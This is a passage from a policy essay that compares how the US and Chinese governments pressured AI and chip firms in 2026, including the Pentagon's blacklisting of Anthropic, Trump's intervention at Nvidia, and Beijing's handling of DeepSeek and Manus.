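Both rulings remain in force. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, but other agencies are free to use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November, the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit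 Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The two courts also gave different accounts of the trigger. Judge Lin blamed Anthropic's public criticism. In its April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the D.C. Circuit named the company's refusal as the "impetus". A company that refuses quietly may lose only a contract if Judge Lin is right, but its refusal is enough to get it blacklisted if the D.C. Circuit is. Neither court suggested that Claude had recently become more capable or that officials had just discovered what it could do.

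Officials reacted very differently when Anthropic did reveal a much more dangerous capability. After briefing senior officials, it announced Mythos Preview and the model's hacking skills on 7 April, five weeks after the blacklisting. By the middle of the month, Amodei was discussing joint work with the White House, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model. The March injunction made this easier by suspending Trump's ban. Even so, the government was seeking Anthropic's help while still describing it in court as a security risk.

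### Nvidia loses and regains its chief executive

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, resigned on 12 November, according to Mediafax's *Pete Hegseth ar fi vrut să oblige Nvidia să-l reinstaleze pe Jensen*. He had admitted to an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law* reports that Trump joined a call with the board to press for Huang's return. The board reinstated him unanimously on 23 November. Vedomosti's *WP* (2026) adds that Trump said the authorities had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang, and that Vice President JD Vance later said there was no federal investigation.

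The Washington Post then reported that the Pentagon had considered going further. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* cites three unnamed people who said that on the weekend before Huang's return, Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the DPA as leverage. The act doesn't let a president choose a company's chief executive, but one administration official said the government could make Nvidia shift more production to military projects, which would have hurt its profits.

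A Pentagon official, also unnamed, said these conversations "never happened". Even if they did happen, it isn't clear that anyone mentioned the idea to Trump or Nvidia, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said the board had not felt threatened. Nobody invoked the DPA. Bill Greenwalt, an expert on the act at the American Enterprise Institute, doubted that it allowed such a use and thought that restricting Nvidia's exports would have given officials more leverage, according to The Daily Beast's *Leak Reveals Pentagon Pete's Wild Plan to Reinstate Sex-Mad CEO*. The Commerce Department's success against Anthropic in June supports his view of export restrictions.

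The evidence for Trump's own pressure is much better, because he described it himself. RMF24's *Prawo z czasów zimnej wojny* reports that he told CNBC he had persuaded the board to rehire Huang. People familiar with the discussions said Trump and Vance thought Huang could steady the financial markets. Trump also had a personal interest in Huang's return. CBS estimated that he gained between $1.3 million and $14.8 million on his Nvidia shares that day.

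Choosing a company's leader is closer to taking command of it than anything the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic. But Trump wanted to restore the founder rather than install an official, and he left the board in place. A scandal set off the crisis, and the company's importance had already been obvious for years.

### What Beijing does instead

Chinese AI companies are less able to quarrel publicly with their government in this way. The Cairo Review article finds no evidence that they are deeply involved in China's military industry, so they may never have had to refuse a contract like Anthropic's. If one did refuse, officials could pressure it through Beijing's ordinary means of steering companies, without first declaring it a danger to the country.

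The article also gives reasons for Beijing to avoid takeovers. China's AI companies depend on talented engineers, foreign developers and commercial customers, and a lab that lost its best people after a takeover could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. The government therefore uses methods short of a takeover, such as having state-owned firms invest in computing centres and using technical standards to draw private companies into national projects.

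According to the article, five developments might lead Beijing to consider harsher measures:

- A lab becomes indispensable and resists state guidance.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
- War or an acute crisis breaks out, perhaps over Taiwan.
- An American or allied lab crosses a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private companies whose interests differ from the state's.
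- Chinese labs rely on foreign computing power or capital in ways the state cannot accept.

Even then, the article expects officials to start with tighter licensing, compulsory access and limits on overseas use.

Two episodes fit the concern about technology leaving the country. In March 2025, about two months after DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous, The Information reported that some of its staff could no longer travel abroad freely. In January 2026, after Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that had Chinese founders and had moved to Singapore, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with the country's export and investment rules.

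DeepSeek is the better evidence for the view that visible success leads the state to intervene, because the company had no known quarrel with officials. But a travel limit keeps knowledge from rivals without changing who runs the company. With Manus, the proposed foreign owner prompted the review, and officials had shown no sign of wanting to run the business.

### Does conflict predict coercion better than capability?

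| Case | What set it off | What officials wanted | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, February 2026 | Refusal of military terms, then public criticism | Unrestricted use | Threatened the DPA, then blacklisted the company |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | A reported way around its safeguards | Denial to foreign users | Imposed export controls for 18 days |
| Nvidia, November 2026 | A leadership crisis | A stable supplier and calmer markets | Pressed the board, and reportedly discussed the DPA |
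| DeepSeek, 2025 | Visible success | Denial to rivals | Reportedly limited travel |
| Manus, 2026 | Sale to a foreign company | Denial to rivals | Reviewed the sale |

In the American cases, disagreement with officials seems to predict coercion better than the disclosure of alarming capabilities or incidents does. Companies disclosed several of these in 2026, but only the Fable 5 report led to a compulsory restriction. That restriction applied to the company that was suing the Pentagon, while OpenAI was free to release Astra.

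However, this result is partly true by definition, because a government has no need to coerce a company that already does what it wants. The claim is useful only if it means that an existing quarrel makes later coercion more likely. Anthropic fits that version only partly, because the quarrel continued throughout but the government took no compulsory action over Mythos in April or over the encryption attack late in the year. Nvidia doesn't fit it at all, because Huang was on good terms with Trump and the disagreement over his job arose only when he left it.

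The comparison also leaves out disputes that ended quietly. Other suppliers may have disliked the Pentagon's terms and signed anyway, or turned down the work without anyone noticing. If many did, disputes lead to coercion less often than the famous cases suggest.

A stronger reply from defenders of the takeover prediction is that capability made these companies worth coercing in the first place. Hegseth would not have threatened to use a wartime law to obtain a mediocre chatbot, and Trump would not have called the board of a minor chipmaker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government coerces 40 per cent of leading AI companies that quarrel with it and 4 per cent of those that don't. For ordinary companies, the rates are 5 per cent and 0.5 per cent. Being a leading company then makes coercion eight times as likely, with or without a quarrel. Someone who studied only leading companies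 would miss this effect and conclude that quarrels explained everything. All the American cases here involve leading companies, so they can't show that capability is unimportant.

Still, the prediction is that *revealing* a new capability leads the state to intervene, and this reply concerns capabilities that officials already knew about. The Pentagon had been using Claude for well over a year when Hegseth made his threats. Claude's usefulness explains why he cared about the terms, but he acted when he did because of the contract negotiations and the publicity. The Cairo Review article gives more weight to revelation. It lists a model crossing a recognized threshold among the events that could push Washington towards harder control, and treats Mythos as an early version of such an event.

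AGI would probably also cause more disputes between the military and AGI's developer, because the military would ask to use it in many more ways and the developer would have more requests to refuse. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons would weaken as models became more reliable, but his objection to mass surveillance would strengthen, because a better model could learn more from the same records. Revealing AGI might therefore start a dispute that leads the government to coerce the developer.

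The form of coercion would depend on whether the government had another supplier. In February, Hegseth could blacklist Anthropic and turn to its competitors. If only one company had AGI, blacklisting it would mainly hurt the Pentagon, so the government would be much more tempted to compel the company to supply the system. The closest case so far is Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. Agencies wanted it and got it by cooperating with Anthropic, but Anthropic had offered them access, so nobody knows what they would have done if it had refused.
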